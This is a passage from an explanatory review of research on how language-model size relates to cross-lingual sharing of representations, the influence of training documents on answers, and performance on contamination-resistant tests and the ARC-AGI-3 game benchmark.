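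Hanna and Ameisen found different circuits for different tasks, and do not think that larger models acquire one general ability to plan. They suggest that a model learns to plan first where planning lowers its loss most. A small model may learn to choose between "a" and "an" but not to prepare a rhyme, because articles matter more to its loss and it is too small to learn both. Their explanation resembles the rule that Huang and colleagues found for rare tasks. If Hanna and Ameisen are right, larger models plan better because they have room for more separate mechanisms.

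## When models store the same knowledge separately for each language

Douglas's claim that larger models share more across languages conflicts with the argument that a model with limited capacity saves space by storing each concept once. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, proposed that a model with few parameters has to use them efficiently, and so is likely to learn what its languages have in common. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, also argue that limited capacity forces models to share. If they are right, smaller models should share more than larger ones trained on the same text.

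Bricken's argument that small models lack room for broad generalisations leads to the opposite prediction. He based the argument on research into superposition, and told Patel that this research shows models are "always under-parametrized".

### Superposition

A neuron is a single unit in one of a model's layers. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is a pattern across several neurons and each neuron takes part in several features. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

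Two neurons can hold three features. Their activity can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and the features as three arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the point lies along that feature's arrow and treats negative values as zero. If only one feature is active, with a strength of 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which count as zero. If two are active at that strength, they partly cancel and each has a reading of 0.5. If all three are active at that strength, they cancel completely.

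Packing features into a layer therefore works well when they are rarely active together. A wider layer has room for many more directions that barely interfere with one another, but a model makes more errors when reading features as it packs more of them in.

Superposition explains how a large model can still be short of room, but it doesn't settle which prediction is right. Storing a thousand concepts separately in two languages takes 2,000 features, while storing them once takes 1,000, plus a few to keep track of the language. Models with the least room should benefit most from this saving, so Bricken's prediction can hold only if something else stops small models from sharing. They might not have room for the circuits that convert each language into shared concepts and back, or training might not lead them to the shared solution.

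### A larger model that shared less

Dufter and Schütze tested the capacity argument with English and an artificial copy of it called Fake-English. They made the copy by giving every English token a different number, so it had the same grammar and meanings as English but no words in common with it. They trained two versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in hidden words, on a simplified New Testament in both languages. The smaller had under 1 million parameters and the larger roughly 90 million.

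Their score for sharing, from 0 to 1, measures how often the model's representation of a word or sentence in one language is most similar to that of its translation in the other.

| Setting | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate signals for word position in each language | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| The same, with two other links between the languages removed | 0.12 | 0.00 |

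The larger model shared less across languages in every setting, as expected from the capacity argument. In the standard setting, the whole difference came from single words, and the larger model matched sentences at least as well as the smaller one.

However, the text had only 228,000 words in each language, so the larger model had nearly 200 parameters per word. The largest model that Kim and colleagues trained on limited text had seven per token, and it needed strong weight decay to avoid overfitting. The larger BERT overfitted, and most of its sharing appeared only after the overfitting began. Its learning rate was also a twentieth of the smaller model's. Dufter and Schütze point out that a model would rarely have so much spare capacity in practice. The standard multilingual BERT, for example, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

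### The same English in several vocabularies

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) avoided this problem by training models on about 131 billion tokens of English web text. Their method resembles Fake-English. The basic vocabulary has 16,384 tokens, and each further vocabulary adds another 16,384 to every token's number. If "apple" is token 500 in the first vocabulary, it is 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. Each vocabulary gets an equal share of the text. Every token starts with its own random values, so a model can only learn that tokens 500 and 16,884 mean the same thing from the contexts in which they appear.

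A model that discovered that the vocabularies were equivalent could learn as quickly as with one vocabulary. A model that kept eight vocabularies separate would learn each from an eighth of the text, and might need up to eight times as many training steps. A model with 41.9 million parameters took five times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5 with eight vocabularies as with one. Adding vocabularies also raised the final loss in models from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters.

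The penalty hardly depended on model size. With two vocabularies, the final loss was about 0.15 higher than with one, both for a model with 14.7 million parameters and for one with about a billion. With eight, it was about 0.42 higher for the smaller model and 0.35 to 0.44 higher for the larger one. Neither prediction fits these results well, since one implies a lower penalty for the smaller model and the other a lower penalty for the larger one. But the similar penalties may have different causes. The smaller model was trained on about 9,000 tokens per parameter and probably had too little capacity. The larger one was trained on about 130 per parameter and may have been affected more by having less text in each vocabulary.

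Howe and Wingate also showed that small models have room for a shared solution, even though ordinary training from a random start doesn't find it. In one experiment, they gave each word the same starting values in every vocabulary and let the copies change independently during training. The model then learned as quickly as one with a single vocabulary. In another, they trained a model on one vocabulary, copied its finished token values to up to seven others, and continued training for 2% as many steps. The loss jumped at first, but the model soon handled all eight vocabularies as well as it had handled one.

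This counts against Bricken's explanation, because these models kept the vocabularies separate even though a shared solution would have fitted. It also counts against the capacity argument, because models that were short of capacity used it for duplicates. The 14.7-million-parameter model learned English as efficiently with a second vocabulary of random tokens as with no second vocabulary, but less efficiently when the second vocabulary held Russian or more English. A second copy of English therefore used up capacity, as a foreign language did.

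One limitation is that every model had the same very low learning rate, a fiftieth of the peak rate for the smallest Pythia model. Such small weight updates might make it harder to bring together representations that start far apart.

### Translated pairs and weight decay

To give the models a direct clue, Howe and Wingate added pairs of passages with the same text in two different vocabularies. The 14.7-million-parameter models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but with few vocabularies, their loss on ordinary text did not fall. With eight vocabularies, it fell once pairs made up at least half of the training text. The billion-parameter model also needed pairs to make up somewhere between a quarter and a half of the text, after which its penalty dropped to between 0.19 and 0.24. With two vocabularies, adding pairs made the larger model slightly worse.

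Weight decay had almost no effect without translated pairs. When pairs made up three quarters of the text, a weight decay of 0.2 lowered the loss of the small model with six vocabularies to 4.07, still above the 3.93 for a single vocabulary. It did not help when there were five vocabularies.

The researchers also rewarded the small model directly for having similar internal activity when it read the same passage in two vocabularies. In their main runs, this removed over 80% of the penalty with six or eight vocabularies, about a quarter with four, and none with two.

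Howe and Wingate have no firm explanation for why these methods work better with more vocabularies. Limited capacity may be the reason, because eight copies of English waste more of it than two. But that doesn't explain why a model 67 times as large needed about the same proportion of translated pairs.

### English and Chinese

To test this on real languages, Howe and Wingate trained models with 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia articles. They trained one version of each model with a single vocabulary for both languages and another with a separate vocabulary for each. The two versions had similar losses on English text, and both did worse than a model trained only on English. The researchers conclude that small models share almost nothing between the two languages early in training.

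This conclusion assumes that separate vocabularies keep languages apart. Dufter and Schütze's small model also had separate vocabularies, but it still linked English with Fake-English. English and Chinese also share few tokens to begin with, so separating their vocabularies may not change much. The runs were short, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about larger models.

They found a more harmful kind of duplication within English. A model with 35 million parameters, trained only on biographies of 15,000 invented people, recalled 83.8% of the facts when completing a biography. When the training data also included the same facts as questions and answers, biography recall fell to 18.8%, although the model answered the questions almost perfectly. Giving the two formats separate vocabularies raised biography recall to 51.5%, so the formats had competed for room in the model instead of reinforcing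 each other.

### Concept neurons in BLOOM

Riemenschneider and Frank studied BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models whose developers published copies saved during training. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they collected sentences that contained the concept and sentences that didn't, translated into BLOOM's languages. They scored each neuron by how well its activity distinguished the two sets, then compared the 500 highest-scoring neurons for each concept across languages.

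At step 1,000, the 560-million-parameter model used largely different neurons for different languages. The overlap was much greater by step 100,000 and changed little from then to step 400,000. By the end, two languages shared on average about a sixth of their 500 best neurons for a concept, while two random sets of that size would share well under 1%.

The researchers then set the Spanish neurons for one concept at a time, such as "earthquake", to their typical level for that concept and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000 the model wrote mainly in Spanish, and at step 400,000 mainly in English, still on the chosen subject. Neurons identified from Spanish text had come to represent the concept more generally, with English as the default output, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neurons identified from Swahili text hardly ever made the model write Swahili at any stage, so languages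 with little training data may benefit less from sharing.

Riemenschneider and Frank interpret these changes as compression, in which a model first stores concepts separately for each language and then merges them because its capacity is limited. The timing is consistent with this interpretation, but it would also be consistent with a model taking a long time to discover what its languages have in common.

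They found the same trends in the version with 7.1 billion parameters, so alignment during training is not limited to small models. But they tested that version on only 100 concepts, using copies from different points in training, and did not compare how much each model shares across languages. Their results therefore don't show whether a model with almost 13 times as many parameters merges its concepts more or less than a smaller one.

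### Shared features in open models

Because of superposition, a model can use the same neuron for different things in two languages. Feature dictionaries reduce this problem. Brinkmann and colleagues used them to study grammar in two models with 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, trained mostly on English, and Aya 23, designed for 23 languages. For each language, they trained a simple classifier to detect a concept such as plural number or past tense from a model's activity, then found the 32 features that influenced the classifier most.

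Up to half of these features were the same across languages. When the researchers removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the classifiers' average accuracy for Llama fell to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features still lowered it to 64%, so the classifiers relied mostly on a few very general features. The overlap was similar in both models despite their different training data.

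Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models with 12 layers and 178 million parameters on five languages, varying the share of English from 20% to 90% of the text. In every mixture, features in the middle layers responded to more languages than those near the input or output. The same happened in a model trained without any English. Increasing the share of English raised the overlap between other languages' features and English ones from 77% to 84%.

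A model with 4 layers and 68.5 million parameters lacked this pattern, and Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a minimum size to develop it. But the smaller model also had a third as many layers and was trained on children's stories instead of web text. Its layers all responded to a similar range of languages, which shows that they didn't specialise but doesn't rule out sharing between languages.

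In a model made for over 70 languages, most features respond to many of them. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* examined one layer of the model, which has 3.35 billion parameters, and classed about 76% of its features as universal and only 1.4% as specific to one language. Irish alone accounted for 41% of the language-specific features. The share classed as universal depends on how weak a response counts as active.

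A feature can also be active in two languages without having the same function in both. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on mathematics problems that a model had solved correctly in six languages. For features active in two languages on the same problem, the researchers replaced their strengths in one language with those from the other and measured how much the output changed.

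Gemma shares about 90% of its features between languages, but this swap changed its most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. In Llama, which shares only about 5%, the swap changed the most likely next token in 9% to 18% of cases. Part of the difference is because each swap replaced over 100 features in Gemma and only about seven in Llama.

The researchers then trained new dictionaries that favoured features active on the same problem in every language. Measured similarity rose at nearly every layer in all five models. In the two Qwen3 models, swapping a shared feature became less disruptive at all 25 layers tested, but in Gemma it became more disruptive at all 16. A higher similarity score therefore doesn't guarantee that features are interchangeable, which is a reason to be cautious about comparisons based on feature overlap, including the one between Haiku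 and a smaller model.

At the layer where each Qwen3 model shared most, the figure was 62% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 51% for the one with 4 billion, so sharing did not increase with size over this small range.

### Recalling a fact in another language

If models store knowledge in a shared form, a fact learned in German should be available in Korean. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ECLEKTIC* with 384 questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as one about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The researchers translated every question into the other 11 languages and asked models to answer from memory.

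Their transfer score is the share of questions that a model got right in other languages, among those it answered correctly in the original language. The overall score is the share of all questions that it got right in both the original language and the others. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the share of facts that the model knew in the original language, shown in the first column of figures here.

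| Model | Known in original language | Transfer score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 60.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 22% | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 12% | 23.5% | 2.8% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 9% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Even the best of these models, which were current in early 2025, failed to transfer about a third of their learned facts between languages. Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer rate was 100% from German to Indonesian, but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese.

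The models mainly had difficulty retrieving the fact. The smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 62.3%. This rose to 70.0% when the prompt named the original language, and to 75.8% when it also gave the article's title. When the prompt included the relevant text, still in the original language, the score was 96.0%. The model could therefore work across languages but often failed to retrieve knowledge it had stored in one of them.

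Goldman and colleagues also compared seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Transfer between languages improved rapidly up to 14 billion parameters, but rose only about 7 percentage points more from there to 72 billion. The overall score kept rising mainly because larger models had learned more facts in the original language.

Two things could distort this comparison, in opposite directions. A small model's transfer score covers only the few facts it knows, about 46 of the 384 for the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. These are probably better-known facts, which are more likely to appear in several languages, so the score may overstate how well small models transfer knowledge. However, a fact may have appeared in a language even if Wikipedia has no article about it in that language. Larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a fact, so some of their apparent transfer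 may be separate memorisation in each language.

### Size, training length and data

The evidence favours Bricken's prediction that larger models share more between languages, but not strongly. Recall across languages improves with size up to a point, and Karne found that larger Gemma 3 models shared more between the two Serbian scripts. The clearest evidence for the capacity argument comes from the BERT model trained on far too little text for its size.

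Bricken's explanation has less support than his prediction. Howe and Wingate's small models had enough capacity for a shared solution but didn't learn one. Larger models may be better at learning one, although the billion-parameter model was no better than the small ones.

Training length makes the effect of size harder to isolate. Sharing between languages developed gradually in BLOOM and late in BERT. Larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so if two models train on the same amount of text, the larger one may share more because it is further along in training. Comparing them at the same loss, as Huang and colleagues did for rare tasks, would help separate the effect of size from that of training progress. Longer training does not always lead to sharing, since Howe and Wingate's models still kept their vocabularies separate after a million steps.

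The training data can matter more than either. In Dufter and Schütze's experiment, the small model's score fell from 0.70 to 0.25 when each language had a different half of the text, and to 0.01 when the word order of Fake-English was reversed. In the standard setting, the larger model scored only 0.12 lower than the small one. Real multilingual text should make sharing easier than it was in Howe and Wingate's basic runs, which contained no translations and used vocabularies with no names, numerals or punctuation in common.

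## Which training documents shape the answers of small and large models

A larger model can store more of its training text, but its answers may not depend on what it has stored. Retraining a model without each document in turn would take too much computation, so researchers estimate a document's effect on an answer with a statistical tool called an influence function.

### How influence functions work

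An influence function estimates how the probability of an answer would change if one training document had slightly more weight in training:

influence ≈ q · H⁻¹ · g

Here g is the direction in which training on the document would move the parameters, and q is the direction that would most increase the answer's log probability. Each is a list with one number per parameter. H is a table describing how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves upward as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less weight to changes that would make the model much worse at predicting other text.

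In an invented model with two parameters, q is (2, 1) and g is (3, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 6 + 1 = 7, with 6 coming from the first parameter. If the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, dividing each product by its parameter's curvature gives an influence of 6/10 + 1/0.5 = 2.6. Most of this comes from the second parameter, because the rest of the training data keeps the first from moving much.

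A score of 1 means adding another copy of the document would raise the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to language models with billions of parameters. The largest network previously studied this way had 300 million. The matrix H has an entry for every pair of parameters, far too many to store, so the researchers approximated it by treating the model's layers as independent. They also left out the attention layers and searched only part of the training text.

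Even an exact calculation would not predict the result of retraining. The formula extrapolates linearly from a tiny change, and it assumes that the model was trained to the lowest possible loss, which developers rarely try to do. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the effect of a small adjustment to a finished model that is otherwise kept close to its current state. They expect it to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of a new circuit.

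### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues compared models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was a school arithmetic problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer shows the steps leading to a total of 72.

When the models were given an arithmetic problem containing the word "clips", an influential document for the smallest model was a court case about whether metal clips should have stopped an elevator from falling. It shared the word "clips" with the problem but had nothing to do with arithmetic. For the largest model, the most influential document solved a trigonometry problem, and the second most influential worked out the average number of friends in a group of four girls.

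Other queries showed the same change:

| Query | Document for the 810-million-parameter model | Influence | Document for the 52-billion-parameter model | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of clips | Court case about elevator clips | 0.411 | Average number of friends | 0.081 |
| A plan for making many paperclips | The word "paper" over and over | 0.910 | Article on the dangers of superintelligent AI | 0.075 |
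| A search program with its variable names disguised | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | 0.149 | The same kind of search in another programming language | 0.015 |
| How economists measure inflation | Textbook passage naming the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | Quiz text naming the Consumer Price Index | 0.055 |

The change does not apply to simple facts, as the last row shows, because even the smallest model's influential documents often contained the answer. It does not apply to famous quotations either. When the query was a passage from the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 documents all contained nearly identical text for every model size.

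The paper prints influence scores for both model sizes on seven queries, and in each case the larger model's document scored lower, by a factor of 2 to 27. This counts against the idea that larger models rely more on individual documents. However, the printed documents are not always the highest-ranked, and a small model may give a sophisticated answer such a low probability that one document can raise that probability a lot.

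A similar problem affects the change from words to themes. Many of the answers came from an AI assistant larger than any of the four models, so the smallest model was often scored on text it could not have written. If that model can't do the arithmetic, it may have no relevant skill for a document about arithmetic to strengthen, while any document containing "clips" makes that word more likely. The comparison therefore shows what influences models of different ability, but doesn't isolate the effect of size.

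Grosse and colleagues also found that a training document's influence carries over to other languages more in larger models, as we would expect from Douglas's claim about shared features. They took the ten English documents with the most influence on each of two English queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English documents had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, and their influence grew steadily with model size.

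Reversing the order of the key phrases, however, removed nearly all the useful influence at every size. The researchers tested this with an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Documents that mentioned the office before the name strongly influenced the model's ability to supply the name. Documents with the name first had much less influence, and deleting the office from them made no difference. Their remaining influence came from the words "Zorald Pfaff" alone, so the model had learned nothing usable from them about who held the office.

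Their explanation is that a model uses its lower layers to process words it has read and its upper layers to predict the next ones. Learning to predict "Zorald Pfaff" therefore changes different parameters from learning what to say after reading that name. This gap appeared even in the largest model's abstract generalisation, although ordinary training might close it in ways that influence functions can't detect.

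### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models retrieve the answers to reasoning problems from their training text. They studied two models made by Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and the researchers ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

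| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Questions about the slope of a line with a method for finding it in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain documents with the result of a step, but they ranked below the top 500 for influence. The influential documents showed how to do that kind of calculation, often in computer code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, even when the numbers differed.

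The larger model relied on fewer documents explaining how to find a slope, and used them for more questions. Eight distinct documents of this kind appeared in its top-100 lists, compared with 18 for the smaller model. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to how much information each answer contained. This difference was greater in the larger model, even on questions that both models had answered.

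The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant, and because similar-looking questions that required no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents.

The larger model was asked about more obscure facts, such as the year a particular library opened, which are less likely to appear in any sample. The fall from 55% to 30% on factual questions therefore does not show that larger models depend less on stored facts.

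*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found the opposite trend. As models grew and trained on more text, the documents that most influenced a factual answer were more likely to state the fact. But even for the largest model, training on documents that stated the fact raised the answer's probability much less than training on the documents the influence method picked.

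*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found a similar difference between facts and reasoning without using influence functions. It measured how closely the output probabilities of Pythia models tracked how often related phrases from a question and its answer appeared together in the training text. A closer match suggests that the model is reproducing its data. As the models grew, the match became closer only for factual questions. In translation and reasoning, larger models produced more original output.

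There is therefore some evidence that larger models depend more on what they have stored when they answer factual questions, where a model has little else to use. For reasoning, the evidence suggests that they depend on it less.

### Testing the estimates by retraining

These conclusions depend on the accuracy of the influence estimates. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that the method performed poorly on most of them. They attribute this to errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

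Ruis and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they checked their own method. They removed the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and trained it again. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

Neither result tests the method on pre-training, where Grosse and colleagues had used it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) does, using pairs of small models. One model in each pair was trained on all the text, and the other on the same text without any sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, so a good influence estimate should rank those sentences highly.

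On average, the influence estimates favoured the removed sentences, but the rankings for single queries were uneven. For "there" in sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences came from the removed set. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure for the model trained on the most text was 30%, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. The estimates for reflexives were significantly more accurate in models trained on less text. For facts, the best figure was 35% with one collection of text and 26% with Wikipedia.

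Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" belongs in "The boy hurt himself". With Wikipedia and one of the three methods tested, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both.

A model can also answer correctly about some facts when the sentences supporting them are left out of its training text. The Wikipedia model answered correctly about roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its text supported. The model trained without the supporting sentences got only 261 of these wrong. The test was multiple choice, so some of its correct answers may have come from general associations, and the filter may have missed some relevant sentences. Still, the number of documents that state a fact is an imperfect measure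 of how much a model depends on its training text.

These results make it unlikely that the shift from words to themes is pure noise. They also show that a document can rank high even if the answer didn't depend on it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2 designs much smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so the estimates could be either more or less reliable for the larger model.

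Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that models of different sizes responded more similarly when they changed whole training sets instead of single documents. They trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten collections of text and measured their loss on six tests. The collections that helped or harmed a 57-million-parameter model generally did the same to the largest model, although the small model used 175 times less computation. The match was weaker for the smallest model on two question-answering tests.

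This need not contradict Grosse and colleagues. A collection of mathematics texts could help a small model by teaching it the vocabulary and a large one by teaching it the methods. The two studies' language models also do not overlap in size, since the largest that Khaddaj and colleagues trained was smaller than the smallest that Grosse and colleagues studied.

### Freshly written tests

Another way to test dependence is to give models questions they can't have seen. Scores on published tests are hard to interpret because the questions often end up in the training text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) showed this by cutting off questions from MATH-500, a standard mathematics test. Given only the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 63.8% of the final answers right. Given only 40%, it still recovered 39.2% of the problems.

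*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, the best-known test built from new problems. It has about a thousand problems that match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public test. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Several families, notably Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave the GSM8K problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. Because the drop affected almost every size within a family, it probably had more to do with training data than with size.

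*From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) allows a closer comparison of model sizes. It puts abstract competition problems into a context. The table shows how four Qwen models, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model, performed on the harder of two reworked versions of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition.

| Parameters | Original problems | Reworked problems | Points lost | Share of score lost |
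|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28.3% | 7.1% | 21.2 | 75% |
| 7 billion | 48.8% | 23.3% | 25.5 | 52% |
| 14 billion | 67.5% | 35.4% | 32.1 | 48% |
| 32 billion | about 70% | 39.2% | about 31 | 44% |

Larger models kept a larger share of their scores, though they lost more points because they started with higher scores. Memory of the original problems is probably not the main reason for the drop, because DeepSeek released these models before the 2025 competition, and the two smallest still lost 70% and 64% of their scores on the reworked 2025 problems. The new versions may be harder to understand.

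Larger models also do better on tests designed to keep memorised answers from helping. *BeyondBench* (2025) uses problems chosen to resist contamination from training data, and *Soohak* (2026) uses problems curated by mathematicians. Both tested Qwen3 models:

| Parameters | *BeyondBench*, accuracy | *Soohak*, easier set | *Soohak*, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28.2% | 35.8% | 2.9% |
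| 1.7 billion | 45.8% | 46.3% | 5.6% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 60.7% | 8.8% |
| 14 billion | 66.3% | 66.4% | 12.1% |
| 32 billion | not tested | 70.8% | 15.3% |

In the *Soohak* figures, a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Larger models keep much of their advantage on tests like these, but most of it should disappear if they mainly recited stored answers.

Larger models sometimes score lower than smaller ones. On the easier *Soohak* set, a later Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 67.7%, below the 71.2% of a related model with 30 billion. Allowing longer answers raised its score to 70.2%, so the length limit explains most of the gap. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 84.1% on basic mathematics, slightly below the 14-billion-parameter model's 86.5%.

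### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 goes beyond new problems of a familiar kind by putting a model into a simple game whose rules and goal it has to work out by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no instructions solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

The score for each level is the ratio of a skilled human player's number of moves to the model's, squared and capped at 100%. A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets 1%, so trying moves at random earns almost nothing.

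Scores rose very quickly. The second column of scores in this table covers setups that keep a model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarise older material when it gets too long. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup of this kind adapted for OpenAI's models (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz.

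| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These gains can't be credited to size alone. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish these models' parameter counts, so outsiders can't plot the scores against size. The same model's score also varies widely with the test setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the jump from 7.8% to 38.3% to two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers requested.

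Developers may also have trained for this kind of game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the test, warns that models can overfit even a carefully built benchmark once training data target it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that such training may explain part of Claude Opus 5's gain on the test, since Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than on the test, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results don't show that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on the actual test.

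Small models can also do well. ARC Prize (2026) gave Tufa Labs a mid-competition award for a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python code. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the contest in December with 72.56%. The winning programs can run offline, so they don't depend on a large commercial model. Their scores can't be compared directly with those of the commercial models, which played under different conditions.

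The results also bear on sample efficiency, because the player can learn from each move. With its reasoning kept between moves, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In 2025, Douglas told Patel that nobody had evidence of models learning as efficiently as people. These results now provide some evidence of it in these games. However, the comparison counts only moves made during the game and leaves out the enormous amount of text the model learned from beforehand.
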